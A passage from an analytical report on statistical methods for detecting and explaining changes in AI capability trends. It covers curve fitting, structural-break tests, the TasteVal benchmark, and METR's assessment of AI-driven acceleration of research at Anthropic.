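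The ranking reverses with an earlier fitting window. Fitted to only the three GPT-4 models up to May 2024, the line predicts a horizon of 6 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the quadratic predicts about 14. The measured horizon was 60 minutes, far above both, but the quadratic came closer because progress was about to speed up. One forecast can't settle which shape is better, which is why Epoch AI averaged over many.

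Epoch AI also started with larger windows, so that each curve had at least four or five points to fit. The first window ended in June 2024 for ECI and in January 2024 for METR's time horizons. At each step, Epoch AI calculated the root mean square error for the next observation alone and for all observations in the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to use the six-month period as the main test.

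### Two lines did best, but only narrowly

Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

But several accelerating curves fit almost as well. Epoch AI checked the rankings by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, and counting how often another curve ranked above the original best fit. It included any curve that did so in at least 5% of the trials among the best-performing fits. Several curves qualified for each of the three measures, so Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

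A six-month test was likely to produce such ties. In the invented example, the quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic curves predict 132.5, 133.0 and 133.3 six months after the last score. Benchmark noise would hide those differences, yet by year 6 the predictions are 240 points apart. Longer tests would separate the curves better, but the record has few periods long enough for them. Some forecasters therefore use a weighted combination of several equations instead of choosing one.

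The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose the candidate curves after the change had happened. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have known to give reasoning models a separate trend line. Validation penalises a curve for fitting noise, but it can't correct for this hindsight.

The choice of shape affects forecasts more than the close ranking suggests. Frontier AI models are now reasoning models, so the split predicts steady progress at the newer, faster pace, while the quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic curves predict that the pace will keep rising. The ECI frontier has so far stayed close to Epoch AI's straight line of 14 points a year, which favours the split. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a slightly faster rise on OpenAI's internal version of the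 index, 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That figure covers a later period and comes from one company, so it is weak evidence of further acceleration.

### Where progress did not speed up

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's restrictions may explain this. An AI model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers have not focused reinforcement learning on these conditions. The other possibility is that a change in slope is hard to detect because the index has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

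The three measures on which progress did speed up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Data from inside AI companies are mixed. Naam estimates that AI models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

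Results differ on longer tasks, where OpenAI estimates that from March to October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are log-odds gains of 1.05 and 1.28. Doubling the task length lowered the log-odds by 0.69 in March and by 0.46 in October, so the gains are equivalent to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, about as fast as METR's trend. Success also fell less steeply with length in October, which would make the 80% horizon grow more slowly than the 50% horizon and could reconcile the two findings. These estimates depend on which tasks researchers chose to give their agents, and that choice may have changed as the agents improved.

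### The sigmoid hypothesis

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as exponential growth. The paper uses METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It fits a single sigmoid to the horizons in minutes and finds an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

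Their fuller equation treats base abilities and reasoning as two technologies that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base and reasoning abilities each follow their own sigmoid over release date, and the reasoning term is zero for AI models without reasoning training. γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off unless a new breakthrough adds a third technology.

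The idea behind the equation is reasonable. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing quickly until the last one flattens, so a series of separate breakthroughs can look like one smooth exponential. But the logarithm of such a product cannot curve upwards, so this simplified version can't produce the acceleration of 2024. The fitted equation can produce it because it adds 1 to the reasoning term, which lets reasoning act as an extra boost.

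The statistical support is weaker. The table gives the average squared error, in minutes squared, on the same AI models that Ge and colleagues used for fitting. The parameter counts leave out the separate slope for each AI model's success curve.

| Curve | Parameters | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 3 | 27 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 |
| Sigmoids for base and reasoning | 6 | 204 |
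| Flexible splines for base and reasoning | 14 | 512 |
| Exponentials for base and reasoning | 6 | 2,875 |

Extra parameters nearly always improve a fit to past data, but the quadratic in the validation example shows that this improvement can be of little value. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the comparison is unfair because the fitting methods differed. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the same squared error that the table uses to compare the curves.

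Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest AI models nearly all the weight. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 300 to the total squared error, while a 10% error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds 0.3. The early years, when growth was most clearly exponential, therefore have little effect on the fitted trend line.

The two-exponential equation in the last row of the table becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is near zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well, but its error is eight times as large. The fitting method must therefore account for much of the difference between rows, so the table can't establish which shape is right.

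### How the plateau forecast has fared

Later releases provide the out-of-sample test that Ge and colleagues called for. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the single-sigmoid fit places at 6 June 2025. METR's time-horizon estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the fit implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 AI models, had already reached 289 minutes on the same version of METR's tasks, but its confidence interval was too wide for that result alone to rule out a 200-minute ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a lower limit of 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes, for the later 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had switched to its newer tasks by then, and these had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the 200-minute ceiling by the same percentage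 gives 310 minutes, still just below the lower limit. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", but the noise would have to be very large for a 200-minute ceiling to be correct.

The two-part equation's prediction concerns a later date and is harder to test. The equation puts the inflection point for reasoning in early June 2026. On METR's long-run trend, the horizon would have doubled by then, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to nearly six hours. After that, the reasoning part could grow by less than a factor of two, and so could the base part, which had passed its halfway mark in 2024. Together they could raise the horizon less than fourfold, which implies a ceiling below about 23 hours, and probably well below that.

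*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report on METR's November update. Recent AI models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work week of 40 hours is well above the implied ceiling. The hours are hard to compare exactly with the older ones because METR used new tasks. However, a plateau should also have appeared in the ECI, where GPT-6 Astra scored almost exactly on the straight line.

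Both plateau forecasts therefore look wrong in their dates and their ceilings. The broader claim, that fast progress depends on a supply of new breakthroughs, is harder to refute, because its defenders could say that 2026 brought one, perhaps in reinforcement learning or in the use of AI models for research. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether another breakthrough is likely, but do not define what would count as one. Unless that is defined before the results come in, defenders of the claim can always attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough.

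## Detecting a change in the trend

Two straight lines always fit a series of scores at least as well as one, so a better fit alone does not show that progress changed pace. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026), a paper on climate data, explains that two lines can reproduce a single line by taking the same intercept and slope, so splitting the data can never increase the total squared error. Tests for a structural break therefore compare the improvement with what noise alone would produce.

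### A break at a known date

The Chow test is for a date chosen in advance. The forecaster fits one line to all n scores and adds up the squared errors, S₀, then fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up theirs, S₁. The test statistic is

F = [(S₀ − S₁) / 2] / [S₁ / (n − 4)]

The second line adds two coefficients, an intercept and a slope, so the numerator is the error removed per added coefficient. The denominator estimates the noise, using the error that remains after both lines are fitted. If the trend has no break, F is usually near 1.

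For example, 18 AI models set an overall ECI record in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. A single line fitted to their scores has a squared error of 166.7. Separate lines fitted before and after 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, have a combined squared error of 19.3. F is therefore (147.4 / 2) / (19.3 / 14), or about 53. Noise alone would produce an F above 3.7 only one time in twenty.

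That threshold assumes independent errors. Near-duplicates such as o3 and o3-pro don't have them, but 53 is far enough above the threshold to allow for some dependence. The threshold also assumes that the forecaster picked the date without looking at the scores, which is doubtful here.

### Searching for the date

When the date is unknown, the forecaster runs the Chow test at every candidate date and keeps the highest F, called sup-F. The search leaves out the ends of the series, where one of the lines would have too few points. These are some of the results for the same 18 records:

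| First AI model after the split | Release | F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 35 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 53 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 0.8 |

F peaks at o1-mini, but neighbouring dates also score highly because they split the models in nearly the same way. A high F at a neighbouring date is therefore not evidence of a separate break.

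The search also makes false alarms more likely. With at least three AI models on each side, the 18 records allow 13 candidate dates. If the 13 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold by luck would be 49%. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the ordinary F table no longer applies. Statisticians use stricter critical values worked out for the search, or a bootstrap, which suits short series better. The bootstrap has four steps:

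1. Fit a single line and keep its errors.
2. Draw errors at random, with replacement, and add them to the line. This makes an artificial series with no break.
3. Run the whole search on that series and record its highest F.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose highest F is at least as large as the real one.

Even a tiny p-value rejects only the hypothesis that the trend is a single straight line. The climate paper proves that if the true trend curves smoothly upwards, for instance as a polynomial, the test will almost certainly report a break once there are enough data. Suppose scores follow t² exactly over 17 evenly spaced releases. This trend has no break, but splitting the series in the middle gives an F of about 99. A forecaster has to fit a curve as well to distinguish it from a break, which is why Epoch AI later compared eight shapes.

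### How many breaks, and of what kind

Piecewise regression extends the idea to several breaks. The forecaster fits the best version with no break, one break, two breaks and so on, and chooses the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln(n)

S is the squared error and k is the number of estimated parameters, including the break dates. The first term falls as the fit gets closer, and the second rises with each added parameter. If every segment has at least three AI models, BIC for the 18 records is 45.8 with no break, 15.7 with one and 16.7 with the best pair. A lower BIC is better, so one break is preferred, though only slightly over two.

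A break can be a jump in level, a change in slope, or both:

score = a + b·t + J·after + δ·(t − t*)·after

Here t* is the break date, and "after" is 0 before it and 1 from then on. J is the size of the jump, and δ is the change in yearly pace. The Chow test checks J and δ together, so a high F can come from either or both. For the 18 records, adding a jump alone lowers the squared error from 166.7 to 132.7, and letting the slope change as well lowers it to 19.3.

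The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters for forecasts because a jump adds the same number of points at every later date, while a steeper slope adds more over time. When o1-mini appeared, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for non-reasoning models and was rising 7.8 points a year faster. One year later the gap was 12.5 points, less than half of which came from the jump.

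### Two descriptions of 2024

In its first analysis of the acceleration, Epoch AI scored 149 AI models released between December 2021 and December 2025, then fitted the trend to only the 17 that set a record. It tried 5,000 break dates and, for each, fitted two lines that met at the break. The best-fitting break was 8 April 2024. The ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

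A model with two lines that meet has four parameters: a starting level, two slopes and the date the lines meet. Its BIC was 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line (lower is better). The difference is equivalent to a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate support for the two-line model, but the single line had the lower BIC in about a fifth of the resampled datasets. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

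The later analysis, which gave 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, differs from the first in three respects.

Epoch AI's later analysis allows a jump between its two trend lines. The first analysis required the lines to meet, so it could only approximate a jump by changing slope earlier. The later analysis's two lines cross in early February 2024 if they are extended backwards, seven months before any reasoning model came out. This probably explains why the first analysis put the break in April, and why even its 90% interval ends before o1-mini's release.

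It also starts later, with GPT-4 in March 2023. The first analysis included a steep rise from Gopher's 104.0 in December 2021 to GPT-3.5's 118.6 in March 2022, which raises the estimate of the earlier pace. Epoch AI urges caution with scores from before 2023, though it found that excluding them did not substantially change its conclusions.

Finally, it groups AI models by type instead of date. Five of the ten non-reasoning models in the later fit came out after o1-mini, and none of the five set an overall record, so 6 points a year is not the pace before the break. A line through only the five overall records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 2.3 points a year.

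The old pace could thus be 2, 6 or 8 points a year, depending on which AI models are included, while the new pace is 14 or 15 in every fit. The new pace is therefore more certain, and it is the number to use in forecasting next year's scores. The claim that progress doubled is much less certain because it also depends on the old pace. Ho and colleagues, using their own scale, also found a break in April 2024, with the pace rising 1.95-fold. Much of their benchmark data is the same as Epoch AI's, so their result is more a check on the method than independent confirmation.

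The ECI records show no clear sign of another break since. Within the 13 reasoning models, the best split starts with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and gives an F of 3.8, below the 4.3 needed even if the break date had been chosen in advance. The September 2026 scores in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* are also close to the existing trend line. All these figures come from the older version of the index, before the move to a Bayesian method that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced on 4 November 2026.

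### TasteVal, a worked example

A narrower measure does show a break in late 2025. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested only proposes experiments, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out, so the test separates research judgement from programming. Each of the eight tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

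The main score is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a result that an AI model reached in 10, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4 scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 AI models, at 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a break in the trend among the 17 AI models that were at the frontier when released. They plotted the logarithm of the multiplier first against release date and then against the ECI, using 3,000 bootstrap series each time. In both searches, the evidence for a break peaked at GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025.

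The published F can be roughly recovered from R², the share of variation that a fit explains. The squared error of a fit is (1 − R²) times the total variation, and the total cancels out of the Chow formula:

F = [(R₁² − R₀²) / 2] / [(1 − R₁²) / (n − 4)]

R₀² is the R² for the single line, and R₁² is the R² for the two lines. Against the ECI, R² rises from 0.85 with one line to 0.95 with two, which gives (0.10 / 2) / (0.05 / 13) = 13.0.

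| Compute multiplier plotted against | R², one line | R², two lines | F from rounded R² | Published sup-F | Bootstrap p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.82 | 0.96 | 22.8 | 26.5 | below 0.001 |
| ECI | 0.85 | 0.95 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 0.003 |

Rounding accounts for the gaps. R² values reported as 0.85 and 0.95 could be anywhere from 0.845 to 0.855 and from 0.945 to 0.955, so F could be anywhere from 10.6 to 15.9.

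The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it, a 4.7-fold speed-up. Measured against the ECI, it doubled every 15.7 points before the break and every 4.6 points after it, a 3.4-fold speed-up. Most of the change therefore remains after accounting for progress in general capability. The date of the break is less certain than the speed-up. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks and runs, the break fell on GPT-5.2 in 48% of the draws and on GPT-5.4 in 20%.

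The same runs, however, show no significant change in trend when scored by the quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used. This performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months throughout, and its highest F across the dates tested was 7.2. If the date had been fixed in advance, an F of 7.2 would have a p-value of about 0.008. The bootstrap, which accounts for the search over dates, gives a p-value of 0.12, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend line.

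The disagreement suggests that part of the break comes from the choice of scale. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, performance rose 3.2-fold and the compute multiplier rose about 10-fold. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, performance rose only 1.6-fold, but the compute multiplier rose 8-fold. This may be because experts improve slowly late in a run, so an AI model that does slightly better overall can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. The gain in compute efficiency would still be real, but it would not require a sudden change in the quality of the AI models' research.

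Jaffe and Sherburn's method of comparison is a less likely cause. They compare older AI models with GPT-4, later ones with the experts and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then link the three scales. Switching baselines could create a false break, but the switches fall around December 2024 and June 2026. The break also remained in at least 82% of draws under every variation they tried, including comparing every AI model directly with the experts. However, they did not report a test against a smooth curve, and the single line's errors are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, a pattern that either a break or a smooth curve could produce.

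Fitting two lines to the trend instead of one changes forecasts substantially. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, a published forecast of AI takeoff. In the model, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that judgement improves as fast in large-scale research as on their one-chip tasks.

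### Placebo dates

A placebo test repeats the analysis at a date when nothing relevant happened. If the effect at the fake date is as large as the effect at the real one, the method is detecting something other than the event. Two studies from 2026 found effects this large at fake dates, though neither measured AI capability directly.

*Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) studied how US patents on AI relate to Google searches about AI. For each month of 2022, it compared a single fit to the surrounding 24 months with separate fits to the two halves of that window. Four of the months had a milestone, such as the launch of ChatGPT in November, and the other eight served as placebos. A higher score means splitting the window helped more. February, a placebo month, scored highest at 0.36, while November ranked eleventh of the twelve at −3.71. Milestone months averaged −2.09 and placebo months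 averaged −2.26.

The study provides no evidence of a sudden break at ChatGPT's launch, but it could hardly have provided strong evidence of one. With eight placebos, even a milestone that ranked above all of them would have a p-value of 1/9, or about 0.11. The windows for neighbouring months also share nearly all their data, so December 2022 is a poor placebo for an event in November.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. It estimates how the number of code changes each developer submitted per month shifted after three releases, adjusting for the developer's accumulated use of AI.

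| Date | Release | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | None (placebo) | −21% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −12% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | −19% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +85% |

The estimated effect for the placebo date was larger than those for two of the three real releases and highly significant (p < 0.001). He and colleagues conclude that the estimates reflect drift over the calendar year, because the company's use of AI was climbing steeply throughout. However, the placebo variable switches on in August 2025 and stays on, so its estimate also includes any effects of the three real releases. Testing a fake date only on data from before September would avoid this problem. The estimates for the real releases still support the conclusion, because it is implausible that two improved AI models would lower output and a third would then raise it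 by 85%.

Developers release AI models so often that almost any date is close to a release. A break in the trend that coincides with a particular release is therefore weak evidence that the release caused it.

### How soon a break becomes visible

Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and detected it within two to three months under moderate noise. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Their method raises an alarm whenever the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set ratio, without a significance test. The method is fast, but in simulations with no acceleration it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some settings. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend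 it only for flagging changes that deserve a closer look.

A stricter test takes longer. The waiting time can be estimated from the 13 reasoning models in the ECI data, which appeared 53 days apart on average and scatter around their line with a standard deviation of 1.16 points. Suppose the pace then changes without a jump. The expected t-statistic for the change in slope is

t = w · (extra points per release) / 1.16

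The factor w measures how clearly a bend stands out from a straight line fitted to all the releases, old and new. It is 0.9 after one new release, 1.7 after two, 2.6 after three, 5.1 after six and 9.0 after twelve. The usual threshold for detecting a change is a t-statistic of 2 if the date of the change is known in advance, and 3 is a reasonable threshold if the date has to be searched for. If the pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, each release gains about 2.0 more points than it would have at the old pace, and t reaches 3.0 after two releases.

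| Change in pace (ECI points a year) | Releases for a 50% chance of detection | Releases for an 80% chance | Months for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 28 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 to 21 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 to 12 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 14 to 17.5 | 9 | 12 | 21 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the errors are independent and the amount of noise is known. A jump in scores would make the change visible sooner, as in 2024, when o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the previous record. But one release can't show whether the slope has changed too. A 25% change in slope would take 21 months to detect reliably, the same length of time as the period from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

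## Working out what caused a change in the trend

A test for a structural break gives the date and size of a change but not its cause, and forecasts depend on the cause. If a company sped up because it adopted a new training method, the gain may fade once it has exploited that method. If the company sped up because its AI models are helping with its research, each better model could speed up the research further. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because outside evaluators have examined its internal records.

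The cause of a speed-up also matters under Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

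### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, who had access to the company between 12 August and 29 October and interviewed employees about fifteen times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. METR's list of the data it saw, quoted on the blog thezvi, includes benchmark scores of unreleased AI models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and internal surveys.

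Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. Full access would not have settled everything, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

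The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers models the company has not released. METR compared the AECI's growth before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR, AECI since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| METR, range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
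| METR, with all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

A pace of 1.9× means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its old speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the system card's because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the code names of three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR's estimate therefore depends heavily on a few recent scores.

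The confidence interval covers only the noise around one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the result ranges from 1.1×, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9×, depending on how the analysis is done.

Adding other developers lowers the estimate from 1.9× to 1.4×. If Anthropic's recent pace is the same in both calculations, the earlier pace across developers must have been about 36% faster than Anthropic's (1.9 / 1.4). METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's figures may understate its earlier progress, in which case Anthropic has sped up by less than 1.9×. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores exaggerate the earlier pace and 1.9× is more accurate.

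Anthropic's private estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the AI models of mid-July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The agreement between the two estimates supports METR's arithmetic, but is weaker evidence about the pace itself because both rest on Anthropic's internal data.

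All these figures concern well-specified tasks. The Associated Press reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messy tasks that neither a program nor a language model can grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes recent scores less precise.

### Why training compute can't explain it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute grew throughout the period, but the old trend already included the effect of steady growth, so compute could have caused the acceleration only if its growth rate had risen.

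METR based its conclusion on internal compute figures that are redacted, but published numbers allow a rough check. Ho and colleagues (2025) give two pairs of coefficients. With the first, 0.12 for compute and 0.37 a year for better methods, compute would have to grow more than 500-fold a year to double the usual pace on its own. With the second, 0.22 and 0.21, it would have to grow about 65-fold a year. Anthropic's entire compute bill grew less than fourfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so METR's conclusion seems to hold even without the redacted figures.

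This rules out only a sustained change in the growth of training runs. A single unusually large run could still have caused a one-time rise in scores, and compute for experiments is a separate input.

### The case for AI assistance

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It based this figure on judgement rather than a forecasting equation. METR had ruled out the most obvious alternative, and it considered the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. It also drew on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

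The 80% applies to the speed-up as of October 2026. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. AI's share of all the extra progress over the year would therefore be below 80%.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal AI model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

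METR had already given reasons for caution. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In METR's wider survey of AI users that month, people reported a threefold median gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work (METR, 2026). The gap may arise because people spend the time they save on less important tasks.

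Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the calculation. Code output is also weak evidence of what caused a change in the trend, because a better AI model writes more code regardless of how its developers improved it.

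A gain in researchers' output doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, since they also need computers to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses this equation:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the effective amount of research work that people and AI models do, and compute here means R&D compute, the computing power used for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress.

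| Gain in research labour | Pace with R&D compute unchanged | Pace with R&D compute raised equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 2× |
| 3.5× | 2.0× | 3.5× |
| 4× | 2.1× | 4× |
| 12× | 3.9× | 12× |

If employees were 12 times as productive, progress should have sped up about fourfold even with no extra compute, far more than METR measured. Doubling the speed of progress would take a 3.5× labour gain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a fourfold gain as AI help as valuable as every employee doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He considered a gain that large very unlikely. So if AI help is the main cause, either the labour gain was larger than he expected or something else increased alongside it.

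### R&D compute as the missing input

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that R&D compute caused much of the speedup. If AI lets researchers write and test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them.

Greenblatt's equation gives the amount. One more unit of compute adds progress in proportion to (labour / compute)^0.55. A company should keep adding compute until the next unit is worth only what it costs. If that cost stays constant, the best ratio of labour to compute stays constant too. When AI multiplies labour by K, the company therefore multiplies R&D compute by K, and progress speeds up by

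K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

In logarithms, labour contributes 55% of the speed-up and compute contributes 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI. AI assistance then accounts for 0.55 × 80, or 44%, and R&D compute for 0.45 × 80, or 36%. The other 20% keeps its unknown causes. For a speed-up of 1.9×, the shares correspond to these factors, which multiply to the total:

| Cause | Share | Factor |
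|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | 44% | 1.33× |
| R&D compute | 36% | 1.26× |
| Other causes | 20% | 1.14× |
| Total | 100% | 1.9× |

K is 1.67, so on the compute account AI would only have to make research labour 1.67 times as productive. With R&D compute unchanged, the same progress would require AI to make it 2.5 times as productive.

METR's findings are compatible with this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in R&D compute, and it saw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of Tadepalli's post, quotes staff interviews in which one researcher says they can "spam 10 ideas" and another says they are limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code.

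The weak point is the assumption of constant cost. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and from paying customers, and either may get more expensive as it adds more research compute. Suppose each doubling of R&D compute makes the next unit 2.5 times as expensive. Under the equation, compute should then grow only as K^0.29, and AI's share of the joint contribution from AI and compute rises from 55% to about 80%. AI would then account for 64% of the whole acceleration, since 20% still has other causes. Barlark relays the same 2.5-fold figure from Tadepalli, who concedes that the cost probably isn't constant. A separate objection is that Anthropic may have been unable to shift compute to research fast enough. Tadepalli would be surprised by that, because he expects frontier laboratories to review their compute allocation every month.

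Spending data suggest that compute explains less of the acceleration than the 36% in Tadepalli's split. Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. For the split to hold, that spending would have risen only threefold without AI help (5 / 1.67). But the company's total compute spending had already been growing about fourfold a year. If fourfold is the right comparison, compute grew by an extra factor of 1.25 (5 / 4), which speeds up progress by a factor of 1.25^0.45, or 1.11. That is about 16% of the acceleration. The estimate is very rough, because the spending includes final training runs and the published amounts are minimums.

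The comparison has to be with expected growth because the equation leaves out how hard it is to find new improvements. Taken literally, the equation implies that a fivefold yearly rise in compute would double the pace of progress every year (5^0.45 = 2.1), which did not happen before 2025. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, partly because of diminishing returns, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the assessment.

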